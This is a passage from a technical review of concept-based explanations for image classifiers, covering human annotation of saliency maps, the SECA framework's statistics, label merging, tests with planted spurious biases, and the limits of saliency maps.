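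Experience didn't help the annotator when she lacked the right word. When labeling a laboratory, she didn't know whether to write "lab tables" or "work benches", and she thought she would have needed to study engineering to label some pictures. Barriuso and Torralba report that she often skipped pictures full of objects she couldn't name. Skipping is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it concentrates the missing labels in unfamiliar scenes.

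Domain experts can supply many of those names. A chemist would recognise the laboratory equipment, and a biologist could write "dorsal fin" where most people would write "fin". But experts cost more, and readers of the explanation may not understand their terms. Experts may also rely on what they know about a scene instead of describing what is highlighted. Their labels can still be imprecise, as when the experts labelled so many language-model units "plural nouns".

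None of these studies asked crowd workers and experts to name the same regions, so none directly measures which group does better. For photographs of everyday things, several crowd workers are probably more useful than one expert, because their disagreements show which names are uncertain. In ManyNames, the name from the earlier dataset matched the most common answer for only 73% of objects, so researchers who rely on a single existing name will often miss the one most people would use. For medical scans or bird species, where most people don't know the names, extra crowd workers would mainly add guesses.

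Crowd workers can also become more consistent by learning from one another. For *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote long descriptions of whole images, starting from a vision-language model's draft. Each person then revised the previous person's text. This produced about 20% more text in 30% less time than having three people write separately. Successive versions became more similar as the project went on, which Garg and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing agreement and quality.

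That similarity is hard to interpret, because each annotator started from someone else's words. They may have agreed with the earlier text or just seen no reason to change it. Revising in turn is a good way to write one thorough description. To find out whether different people see the same thing in a region, researchers should collect each person's answer before showing them anyone else's.

### Screening, pilots and worked examples

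Researchers usually screen crowd workers by their record. Singla and Feizi required an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, ten times as many as Hernandez and colleagues required. An approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but those tasks may have had nothing to do with describing images. The MILANNOTATIONS test was closer to the job, but it tested whether workers could recognise a good description, which is easier than writing one. Singla and Feizi also rejected short, generic explanations and offered a bonus for detailed ones.

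Relatively few people can supply a large number of answers. The 841 ManyNames workers each named between 9 and about 17,000 objects. When researchers extended *Salient ImageNet* to the remaining 768 categories, 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, according to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022). If one of them always writes "animal" instead of "dog", that habit can affect a noticeable share of the labels. Limiting the number of tasks per person would reduce this risk but would require recruiting and screening more people.

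Pilot studies reveal problems that screening can't fix, because even careful workers can misunderstand a task. In the ManyNames pilots, some people saw a box around a jacket and named the man wearing it. Silberer and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added a first round in which nine workers per image could report an unclear box or a hidden object. They then discarded about 5,500 of the 31,000 images. Lee and colleagues found in their pilot that colouring the highlighted area red could hide what was in it, while a transparent overlay was hard to see on white areas. For the bird images, they therefore showed both versions next to the original photograph.

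The wording of the question could change which features *Salient ImageNet* reported as spurious, even with the same network and images. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object was. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, reasonably, since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers changed the question to whether the feature was part of the object, and under that definition limbs counted as part of the dog.

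They also put worked examples beside each possible answer. A cat's whiskers were part of the main object, a branch was separate from the bird sitting on it, and the water behind an albatross was background. Such examples clarify the boundaries between fixed answers, but in open naming they could influence what people write. Someone who has just read "whiskers of a cat" may look for body parts and overlook the texture of the fur. Researchers can reduce this risk by including examples of colours, textures and whole scenes as well as parts, and by testing in a pilot whether different examples lead to different names.

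## Merging the answers into one explanation of the classifier

Even a small study leaves researchers with hundreds of images and several people's words for each one. To explain the classifier, they have to turn those words into a statement such as "stripes count towards 'ambulance'". The fullest published procedure for doing this is SECA, a framework by Balayn and colleagues (2021). One of them developed its forerunner, SEFA, in a master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), which describes many of the same experiments in more detail. Both explain networks that do one of three tasks: telling men from women in street surveillance pictures, ambulances from moving vans, or lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish) from one another.

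### From saliency maps to a table

SECA starts with a random sample of images and makes a saliency map for each. The simplest kind, the 2013 method mentioned earlier, is the derivative of the predicted category's score S with respect to the pixels of the image x:

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

These maps tend to be speckled with irrelevant pixels. SmoothGrad, the method Balayn and colleagues chose, makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise ε_i to each, and averages their maps:

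M_smooth(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε_i)

Speckles that change from copy to copy mostly cancel out. Ten copies with a little noise were enough for these tasks.

Annotators then draw a box around each highlighted thing and enter one word for its type and others for its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Several people label each image. Soilis proposed keeping a word only if at least half of them used it. SECA instead keeps the words of everyone who spent more than a minimum time on the image. This preserves precise terms that only one person knew, but it also keeps mistakes that only one person made.

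Reconciliation comes next. Software corrects the spelling, removes capitals and spaces, and looks up each word's *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar sentences have similar embeddings. An algorithm called K-means sorts the words into k groups by assigning each word to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its words, and repeating. To choose k, the researchers used the silhouette score:

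s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a word's average distance to the other words in its group, and b is its average distance to the words in the nearest other group. A negative score means the word would fit better in another group. Balayn and colleagues looked for a k that gave even scores across the groups and no negative ones, and settled on 125 groups for their crowd workers' words. Each group takes the name of the word closest to its centre. Bianchi and colleagues merged their players' labels in a similar way, but first deleted the category's name from them, because software might otherwise have treated "ear of the dog" and "dog paws" as similar.

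The merged labels go into a table with one row per image:

| Image | Network's answer | stripe | orange | orange stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | van | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | van | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Image 2 could show a van with a white stripe and orange lettering. Separate columns for the object, the colour and their combination let researchers check whether stripes, anything orange, or only orange stripes are associated with the answer "ambulance". The table uses the network's answer, even when it is wrong, because the aim is to explain the network.

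A 1 in the yes/no table doesn't show how strongly the map highlighted something, so Soilis also tried a version that used the average brightness inside each box. This barely changed the results for pedestrians, but it changed those for vehicles. Annotators had recorded a window together with the vehicle's side in 61% of ambulances and 31% of vans, so the yes/no table showed a clear association between the pair and ambulances. But the map highlighted the pair more brightly when it appeared on a van, and the association was no longer significant in the brightness version.

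### What Cramér's V measures

Suppose the network classified 150 images as ambulances and 150 as vans, and annotators recorded a stripe in 120 of the ambulances and 20 of the vans. If stripes had nothing to do with the network's answer, the 140 images with stripes should divide about equally between the two categories. The expected counts are in brackets:

| | Stripe | No stripe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
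| Ambulance | 120 (70) | 30 (80) | 150 |
| Van | 20 (70) | 130 (80) | 150 |
| Total | 140 | 160 | 300 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E, each divided by the expected count. Every difference here is 50:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2 × 2,500/70 + 2 × 2,500/80 ≈ 134

For a table of this size, chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 134 is very unlikely to be an accident. But chi-square also grows with the number of images. The same percentages in 600 images would give about 268, although the association would be no stronger. Cramér's V corrects for this:

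V = √(χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1))) = √(134/300) ≈ 0.67

N is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns, not counting totals. V is 0 if stripes are equally common in both categories, and 1 if every ambulance has one and no van does, or the reverse. When two categories are the same size and a concept appears in about half the images, V is close to the difference between the percentages of images in each category that show the concept. Here, 80% of ambulances and 13% of vans have a stripe, a difference of 67 percentage points.

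A V of 0.67 means that the word "stripe", as people applied it to highlighted regions, is a good clue to the network's answer. It doesn't mean that stripes account for 67% of the network's decisions, or that painting a stripe on a van would make the network call it an ambulance. In the real vehicle task, "stripe" scored about 0.5.

Testing many concepts at once produces false alarms. Soilis's table for the pedestrians had 1,265 columns, or 3,932 with columns for the absence of a concept. If none of them were related to the network's answer, about 63 of the 1,265 or 197 of the 3,932 would pass a 5% significance test. With 300 images and two categories, a V of 0.11 is enough to pass, so the researchers disregarded concepts with a V below 0.2. At that cut-off, chance should produce only about two false alarms in 3,932 columns.

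SECA also has a tool that searches for combinations of concepts, in rules such as "stripe and window → ambulance". It ranks the rules by *lift*, which is a category's share of the images with the concept divided by its share of all images. For the stripes, this is (120/140) / (150/300), or about 1.71. A single annotation mistake can distort the ranking. In one of Soilis's tests, annotators recorded "white year" in 74 women's pictures and, by mistake, in one man's. The concept dropped to eleventh place because every concept found in only one category tied for first, however rare it was.

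Another tool, a decision tree, predicts the network's answer through a series of yes/no tests on the concepts. Because the data had 78 columns and only 300 images, the tree's later tests mostly fitted chance patterns in the sample. Soilis therefore preferred chi-square and Cramér's V.

### Tests with planted biases

No one knows in advance which concepts a network uses, so the researchers trained networks on pictures with known giveaways. They stamped text onto the pedestrian pictures in four different ways:

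| Text on women's pictures | Text on men's pictures | Strong associations (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | "hour" and "minute" (0.93) |
| White date | Yellow date | "yellow" (0.94), "white" (0.83) |
| Date, or date with time and city | Date and time, or date and city | "city" without "hour" (0.46), "city" with "hour" (0.45) |
| White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | "yellow hour" (0.60), "white minute" (0.53) |

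The networks classified at least 98.98% of the stamped test pictures correctly, compared with 76% for a network trained on the originals, so they had evidently learned to use the text. SECA's output included the identifying text every time. The third design was the hardest because cities and times were equally common in both groups, and only their combination identified the group.

Cramér's V doesn't show which category a concept goes with. Balayn and colleagues put the times on the men's pictures, but write that "hour" and "minute" were associated with women. Swapping the categories would leave V at 0.93, so readers also need the percentages.

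Other tests used biases that could arise naturally. The researchers trained a network on men photographed from the front and women photographed from behind. "Hair" was then associated with women (0.71) and "neck" with men (0.61). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because faces and necks were visible mostly in the men's pictures. Annotators who boxed random parts of each person would probably have produced a similar result.

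The fish task offers a better comparison because the researchers explained two networks that classified the same kinds of images. One had learned a thousand categories, and the other had further training on only these three. That training should encourage it to use backgrounds, since the sharks are almost always in the sea and people are often holding the tench. For the second network, "grass" scored 0.58 and "trees" 0.47, and neither appears in the published results for the first. Balayn and colleagues say that background concepts weren't relevant to the first network, but their results for it include "water" at 0.6 and "white plate" at 0.31. "Water" rose only to 0.7 after the extra training, so at least for water the networks differed in degree.

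The researchers made all the labels for these tests themselves, and they knew which biases they had planted. According to Soilis, one person labelled each task after the two annotators had agreed on what to call things, and they corrected leftover differences such as "cap" and "hat" by hand. The tests therefore show that the table and the statistics can recover a bias when annotators describe it consistently, but not that crowd workers' labels would work equally well. A crowd worker might have typed "text" or "numbers" for both kinds of stamp, and the table would then not have distinguished dates from times.

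### Comparison with automatic grouping

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts images into segments of several sizes, groups segments that the network represents similarly, and scores each group's importance to a category from 0 to 1. It needs no annotators, but the groups it returns have no names.

In Soilis's results, SECA's strongest concepts for ambulances were stripes, alone or with a window, mirror or tyre. Soilis interpreted ACE's top five groups as "black bumper", "black or grey tyre", "black", "orange or red" and "grey window or bumper". For the pedestrians, SECA's main concepts were about hair length, while ACE's were mostly colours, with grey important for both men and women.

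Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers named the patches. If no object appeared in at least three of a group's ten patches, Soilis recorded only the colour. One group showed black tyres, bumpers and sides of vehicles, and was therefore named "black". Another person might have called it "parts of a vehicle". The same researchers also labelled the images for SECA and judged which results were more useful.

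The methods also measure different things. SECA's ranking shows what distinguishes an ambulance from a van, while ACE's scores show what makes this network classify an image as "ambulance" rather than as any of its 999 other categories. Annotators recorded something black in 83% of ambulances and 75% of vans, so "black" had a V of only 0.09, but ACE gave it the maximum score. Both results could be right, because a network may need dark tyres and bumpers to recognise any vehicle. A low V is therefore not evidence that the network does not use a concept.

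SECA's clearest advantage is that researchers can ask about combinations of features. For example, a highlighted vehicle side was associated with "ambulance" if a stripe was also highlighted, but with "van" if the chassis was. ACE can express such a combination only if both features appear in the same patch.

### How many images are enough

To find out how many images SECA needs, the researchers labelled 800 per task. They compared the results from 400 of these with results from smaller samples, repeating the process ten times. With 300 images, they recovered nearly all the concepts whose V was above 0.2, and with 200 images, at least 90% of them. For concepts with V above 0.4, 100 images were enough. With 300 images, the average error in V was 0.026.

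These figures measure how stable the results are. The reference came from the same annotators and the same kind of saliency map, so any mistake the annotators made consistently would count as correct. The tasks also had only two or three categories. Labelling 300 images took a trained annotator three to five hours. At that rate, labelling 100 images for each category of a thousand-category network would take at least 1,000 hours.

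### How granularity changes the conclusion

Balayn and colleagues relabelled the fish task at three levels of detail, for the network with the extra training:

| Level | Labels for the animal | Labels for the background | Some of the strongest concepts (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | "lobster" | "background" | "lobster" (0.95), "tench" (0.92), "shark" (0.83) |
| Medium | "lobster claw", "tench body" | "water", "food", "human body part" | "tench body" (0.89), "lobster claw" (0.85), "blue water" (0.75) |
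| Fine | Smaller parts where people could identify them | "face", "grass", "plate" | "tench body" (0.90), "lobster claw" (0.83), "face" (0.65) |

The coarse labels give the nearly circular explanation that the network recognises lobsters by looking at lobsters. They also show that it uses the background, but not which part of it, so a developer wouldn't know what to change. The medium labels show that the network associates human body parts with "tench", and the fine labels show that the face is the strongest cue. A developer could then add training photographs of tench without people.

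Fine labels can also mislead by splitting an object into parts that each score lower than the background. At the medium level, no concept for a part of the shark scored much above 0.65, while the background scored 0.74, which could suggest that the network recognises sharks mainly by the sea around them. When the researchers combined all the shark parts into one column, it scored 0.83, above the background, although the network's outputs hadn't changed.

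Balayn and colleagues recommend collecting the most specific labels and combining them afterwards with OR, as in "fin OR head OR body". This is sensible, since researchers can later turn "dorsal fin" into "fin" but can't recover "dorsal" from "fin". They do need to know which labels belong together. Finer distinctions between colours made little difference, perhaps because people can name only a limited number of shades.

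### Crowd workers against trained annotators

For the fish task, Balayn and colleagues also hired crowd workers, with three people labelling each image. They compared the resulting explanation with the one based on their own labels. *Precision* is the share of concepts in the crowd's explanation that also appeared in the authors', and *recall* is the share of the authors' concepts that appeared in the crowd's:

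| Detail in the authors' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The crowd's explanation included the main biases: water for sharks, plates for lobsters, and grass, trees and body parts for tench. At the finest level, though, more than half of its concepts had no match in the explanation written by Balayn and colleagues, who attribute most of this gap to vocabulary. For instance, they had written "shellfish" and "sauce", while the crowd had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Only a few concepts, such as lemon and corn, were really missing.

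If people saw the same things and only used different words, broader labels should make the two explanations agree more closely. Recall rose from 0.61 to 1.0, as expected, but a perfect score is easy to reach at the coarsest level, where the list contains little besides the three animals, "background" and colours. Precision rose only from 0.48 to 0.57, and the error in V more than doubled.

Balayn and colleagues attribute the larger error to having broadened only their own labels. This meant comparing their "lobster" with the crowd's "claw" and "antenna", which could also have kept precision low. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the figures can't show how much of the gap is due to vocabulary. A fairer test would broaden both sets of labels in the same way and have people check the remaining mismatches beside the images. Some may be disagreements about what the picture shows, since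 soup and sauce are different foods. The test would also need two trained annotators working separately, because their explanations wouldn't match perfectly either.

Even if vocabulary explains the whole gap, it would still affect anyone who used SECA with crowd workers, because their V scores would be based on the crowd's inconsistent wording. The crowd's scores differed from the authors' by 0.18 on average, about seven times the error from using a sample of 300 images. Labelling more images won't fix this if people keep using different words for the same thing.

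Crowd workers contributed terms that the authors hadn't used, such as "caudal fin" and "dorsal fin". But they took an average of 28 minutes to label ten images, so having three people label each of 300 images would take about 42 hours of work.

### When merging goes wrong

SECA's clustering handled many cases well, combining "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". Balayn and colleagues also report three kinds of mistake:

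- It put a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment, because the software had only one embedding for the word and didn't know that the picture showed a lobster.
- It merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which are related but differ in granularity.
- It split people's heads between two groups, after crowd workers had written "boy head", "man head", "woman head" and "human head". "Human" ended up with "animal", and one of the two groups then seemed irrelevant to the network's answer.

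The ambulance example shows what such mistakes do to the numbers. Suppose half the annotators call the stripe a "band" and the software fails to merge the words. If each image gets only one of them, each column now has 60 ambulances and 10 vans:

| Column | Ambulances | Vans | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stripe", correctly merged | 120 | 20 | 0.67 |
| One of two unmerged words | 60 | 10 | 0.39 |
| One of five unmerged words | 24 | 4 | 0.23 |
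| "cross" | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "crossing" | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| "cross" and "crossing", wrongly merged | 80 | 20 | 0.42 |

Splitting the label across several words weakens the association because ambulances whose stripe was given another name count as having no stripe. With two words, V drops from 0.67 to 0.39, and with five it is barely above the cut-off, even though the pictures and saliency maps are the same.

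A wrong merge can create a false association. Suppose "cross" means the emblem on an ambulance and "crossing" means a pedestrian crossing, which is equally common in both categories. If the software merges them and calls the group "crossing", the explanation will be that the network recognises ambulances partly by pedestrian crossings.

Merging can also hide an association when the merged concepts are associated with opposite classes. Embeddings often place opposites close together because people use them in similar sentences. In Soilis's pedestrian task, annotators recorded long hair in 51% of women's pictures and 5% of men's. In another sample, they recorded "short" in 9% of women's pictures and 70% of men's. If software merged "long" and "short" into "length", and no picture had both, "length" would apply to about 60% of women's pictures and 75% of men's. V would fall to about 0.16, putting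 the network's most important clue below the cut-off.

Balayn and colleagues expected that annotation errors would not affect the explanation, because they kept only statistically significant results. That filter removes errors that are rare or spread evenly over the categories. It wouldn't remove the false "crossing" result, which has a chi-square of 54, because a significance test can show that a column is related to the network's answer but not that the column is named correctly.

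Changing the number of groups reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in grouping nearly 14 million tags that describe text. The software combined unrelated concepts when it used few groups and risked splitting related ones when it used many. After clustering and naming, the resulting 62,000 concepts still included many duplicates, and another round of merging reduced the total to about 33,000.

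### Newer ways of merging labels

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses SECA's combination of K-means, the silhouette score and the word nearest each centre to measure how redundant a large vocabulary is. Its 120 groups have a median of 110.5 terms and contain related words as well as synonyms. Groups that broad are adequate for estimating redundancy, but they would erase most of the distinctions in an explanation.

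Other methods compare meanings more directly. *HEDGE* (2025) includes a set of answers about medical images, such as "No findings" and "No observed abnormality". Clustering by embeddings sorted them into ten groups, several of which differed only in wording. Software that checked whether one phrase implied another sorted them into two. Such a check could also help when labels differ in specificity, since "caudal fin" implies "fin" but not the reverse. In *VIGOR* (2026), a language model receives the entire list of visual concepts and removes duplicates, including plurals and spelling variants. Without the pictures, though, it can't determine which kind of antenna an annotator meant.

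*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) uses images to compare phrases. It measures how well each phrase fits the images in 1,298 object categories, and merges phrases that fit the same categories. Every pair of phrases in a group must have a correlation of at least 0.5, so that a chain of similar phrases can't pull in an unrelated one. For example, "soft" matched "fluffy" but not "furry", so it remained separate. This method needs a wide variety of categories. With only lobsters, sharks and tench, "claw" and "antenna" would both fit only lobsters, and the method would probably merge them.

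Zhou and Gerych also filled in their table differently, in two rounds. A vision-language model first listed properties of each image without a checklist, giving 8.2 per image on average. It then answered yes or no to each of the 256 merged concepts for every image, which raised the average to 22.5. The first round had therefore missed most of the properties that applied to an image, and a statistical analysis would have counted them as absent. SECA's table has the same weakness, because a 0 for "stripe" can mean either that no stripe was highlighted or that nobody mentioned it. Human annotators could do a similar second round using the merged labels as a checklist, but checking 125 labels for each of 300 images would mean answering 37,500 questions.

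Researchers can avoid most merging by fixing the names in advance. Balayn and colleagues ruled out automatic naming in 2021 because the software they tried labelled an ambulance "bus". In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) used a newer model that can outline any object or part when given its name. They asked ChatGPT for twelve parts that help identify each category, edited the lists, and averaged the saliency map inside each outlined part. The eyes ranked highest for Chihuahuas.

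The researchers also trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in their results once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one, while accuracy changed by only 3.6% even when 25% had one. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list themselves. They acknowledge that the outlining model can miss objects, name them wrongly or outline a whole object instead of its parts, and that an expert still has to choose suitable names.

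## Finding what was lost because it was not highlighted

Annotators describe what a map highlights, so a concept the map doesn't highlight gets no label, even if the network used it. Readers of the explanation will probably conclude that the network ignored it. For example, "grass" is absent from SECA's results for the first fish network, which could mean that the network didn't use grass or that the maps rarely highlighted it.

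### What missing labels do to the ambulance example

In the earlier example, 120 of 150 ambulances and 20 of 150 vans had a stripe, which gave a Cramér's V of 0.67. Suppose the photographs and the network stay the same, but annotators record fewer of the stripes:

| Stripes recorded | Ambulances | Vans | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 120 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Half of those in each category | 60 | 10 | 0.39 |
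| 20 of the 120 on ambulances, all 20 on vans | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| None on ambulances, all 20 on vans | 0 | 20 | 0.27 |

Losing half the stripes in both categories weakens the association as much as splitting the label between two words did. Uneven losses are worse. In the third row they remove the association, and in the last row they reverse it. The reversed association passes SECA's cut-off of 0.2, so the explanation would be that stripes count towards "van".

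Software can easily lose a concept in some images and keep it in others if it keeps only the regions at least half as bright as the brightest point on the same map. Suppose a stripe has a brightness of 0.4 on every vehicle. On an ambulance, the siren has a brightness of 1, so the cut-off is 0.5 and the stripe disappears. On a van, nothing is brighter than the stripe, so the cut-off is 0.2 and the stripe stays. A missing label is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the concept.

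### How a concept goes missing

A concept that the network uses can fail to get a label in at least six ways:

| What went wrong | Example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| The map leaves the concept dark | A blurred background that gives away the category | Sharpening the background changes the network's answer |
| A threshold removes it | A stripe next to a much brighter siren | The label appears when researchers lower the threshold |
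| It has no place of its own | A disease that changes the texture of a whole leaf | Deleting the brightest pixels does no more damage than deleting random ones |
| Its absence is the evidence | A van that the network recognises partly because it has no stripe | Adding a stripe lowers the score for "van" |
| It occurs in images nobody sampled | A hospital tag on a small share of X-rays | The network makes mistakes that the explanation can't account for |
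| Annotators can't name it | The strip where a cat's nose, fur and whiskers meet | People skip the region or give unrelated answers, but covering it changes the score |

The blurred background comes from an experiment in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks to associate one category with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on one of these signals if adding it to other images made the network switch to that category more than 85% of the time. Four kinds of saliency map could mark the tag and the stripes, but none reliably revealed the blur. Even if a map had highlighted the background, annotators might well have written "trees" instead of "blur".

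Thresholds are easier to investigate because researchers choose them. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues divide images into segments and ignore any that cover less than 1% of the picture. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, this removes any segment smaller than about 500 pixels, such as a stripe 120 pixels long and 4 pixels high.

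Researchers can also remove concepts deliberately. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) produce rules about the parts of an object and their positions, such as a bird's head being above its body. They didn't find relations involving the background meaningful, so they dropped them, and the remaining rules covered fewer images. If a network used the background, dropping these relations would hide that from a developer who needed to know it.

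#### Concepts with no place of their own

Colour, texture and layout can belong to the whole picture, leaving no small region for a map to mark. A *deletion test* can help reveal such cases. Researchers remove pixels in order of their brightness on the map, measure the network's confidence as they go, and calculate the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster. They then repeat the test, removing pixels in random order.

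The test worked as expected on a network that recognises hand signs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion, so confidence fell about 2.6 times faster when the highlighted pixels were deleted first. *AgroVisNet* (2026) used a similar test on a network that identifies diseases from photographs of leaves. Two kinds of map scored 0.356 and 0.340, while random deletion scored 0.225, so deleting the highlighted pixels did less damage than deleting random ones. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the evidence being spread over the leaf, which left a lot of informative texture after the brightest region was deleted.

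This result doesn't prove that the network used texture. A map that highlighted the wrong place would also do badly, and random deletion may lower the network's confidence just by making the image look strange. The maps did better than random in the opposite test, which restores the highlighted pixels first. This suggests that the highlighted region contained useful evidence, but that many other regions did too.

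#### Evidence from absence

Saliency maps can mark only what is in the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show why this is a problem when a network relies on something being absent. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can learn this with two connections. One raises the unit's activation when the image contains, say, a vehicle, and the other, which has a negative weight, lowers it when the image contains a stripe. The unit then responds most strongly to vehicles without stripes.

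One experiment used a tiny network trained to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The ordinary map for "no green pixel" highlighted the red and blue pixels, although these didn't distinguish the categories. An annotator could not have worked out the real rule from that map.

Larger networks use absence too. The researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last main layer of VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. The small effect of the random patches shows that most of the larger drop wasn't simply due to an odd square in the corner. The researchers also found some units that responded to one breed of dog and were suppressed by features of a similar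 breed.

SECA can include a column for the absence of each concept, but "no stripe" has the same V as "stripe" because each column is the reverse of the other. With two categories, the table therefore can't distinguish a network that uses stripes as evidence for ambulances from one that uses them as evidence against vans.

#### Images nobody sampled and regions nobody can name

A map of an X-ray without a hospital tag can't highlight the tag, however heavily the network relies on it. If only 1% of X-rays have a tag, a random sample of 100 will contain no tags about 37% of the time. Fel and colleagues warn that a set of only correctly classified images may also lack the concepts behind a network's mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' 50 images were all correctly classified, so their labels can't show what causes that network's mistakes. Researchers can reduce the risk by deliberately including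 misclassified and unusual images.

Even when a map highlights the right region, annotators may have no name for it. In a user study for *ConEx* (2026), a method that makes saliency maps for concepts, 58 people first judged whether each concept was recognisable and then described the recognisable ones in one or two words. This is useful because it records which concepts people couldn't recognise. If researchers delete blank answers, nobody can later tell an unnamed region from one that the map never showed.

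### Highlighted concepts that the network does not use

The opposite mistake also happens when a map highlights something that had little effect on the network. Annotators will then give it a sensible but irrelevant label.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that people define with example images. They also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They collected pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, wrote a caption in each, and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy again. If a network still did well, it must have learned to use the picture. The accuracy without captions therefore showed roughly what each network relied on, and they could judge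 the maps against that.

Fifty crowd workers each saw maps for one of two networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and the other with random words as captions. In each of six tasks, workers looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

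For taxis, both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. But people thought the caption mattered more to one network, and they saw no clear difference for the other, even though it had learned from random captions that couldn't have helped it.

The study covered only three categories and two kinds of map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often maps mislead people in general. It also doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them. Either way, if annotators can't tell whether a map highlights the taxi or the word below it, their labels won't reliably show what the network used.

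Adebayo and colleagues found more direct evidence of false alarms in their 2022 experiment. They added a tag to pictures of dogs and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two maps are identical:

| Kind of map | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
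| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps looked almost as much like the ideal when the network ignored the tag as when it used the tag. Plain gradient maps looked slightly more like the ideal when the network ignored it. An annotator would probably have written "tag" for both networks.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a network that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling people who saw the maps about possible planted signals didn't lower their median rating further. Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV results gave a median of 2. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and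 argues that some explanations may help to detect signals nobody knew about.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A map can look convincing even if it depends very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network could memorise these labels but couldn't learn what the categories looked like, so its maps should have differed from those of a properly trained network.

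Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even after the researchers had randomised the whole network. Maps from integrated gradients changed numerically, but the outline of a bird remained visible with several blocks of layers randomised. Someone asked to name the highlighted region would still have said "bird", although the network could no longer recognise birds.

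These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The researchers analysed a single-layer network to find out why. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels affect the filters in the same way, so they get the same value on the map. At an edge, the values differ, even if the filters are random. Hinns and Martens had a related problem in 2025. Their maps tended to be brightest at the edges of segments, so they extended each outline by two pixels to include those edges.

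SECA used SmoothGrad, and Bianchi and colleagues used Grad-CAM. Both kinds of map changed when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, which shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they include everything important. SmoothGrad was also one of the methods that people failed to interpret in the TCAV study.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent studies have found problems with the tests as well as the maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of map for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. The results of their deletion tests depended on how they removed a region. When they replaced it with an extremely dark value, the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random deletion scored 0.355. When they instead made the network leave the region out of its calculations, random deletion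 scored 0.512 and the best maps scored 0.336. The dark patches had probably disrupted the network so much that their location hardly mattered.

Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed, but the differences for the two best methods were smaller than the margins of error. The results show more clearly that a poor score on a deletion test may be caused by the test itself.

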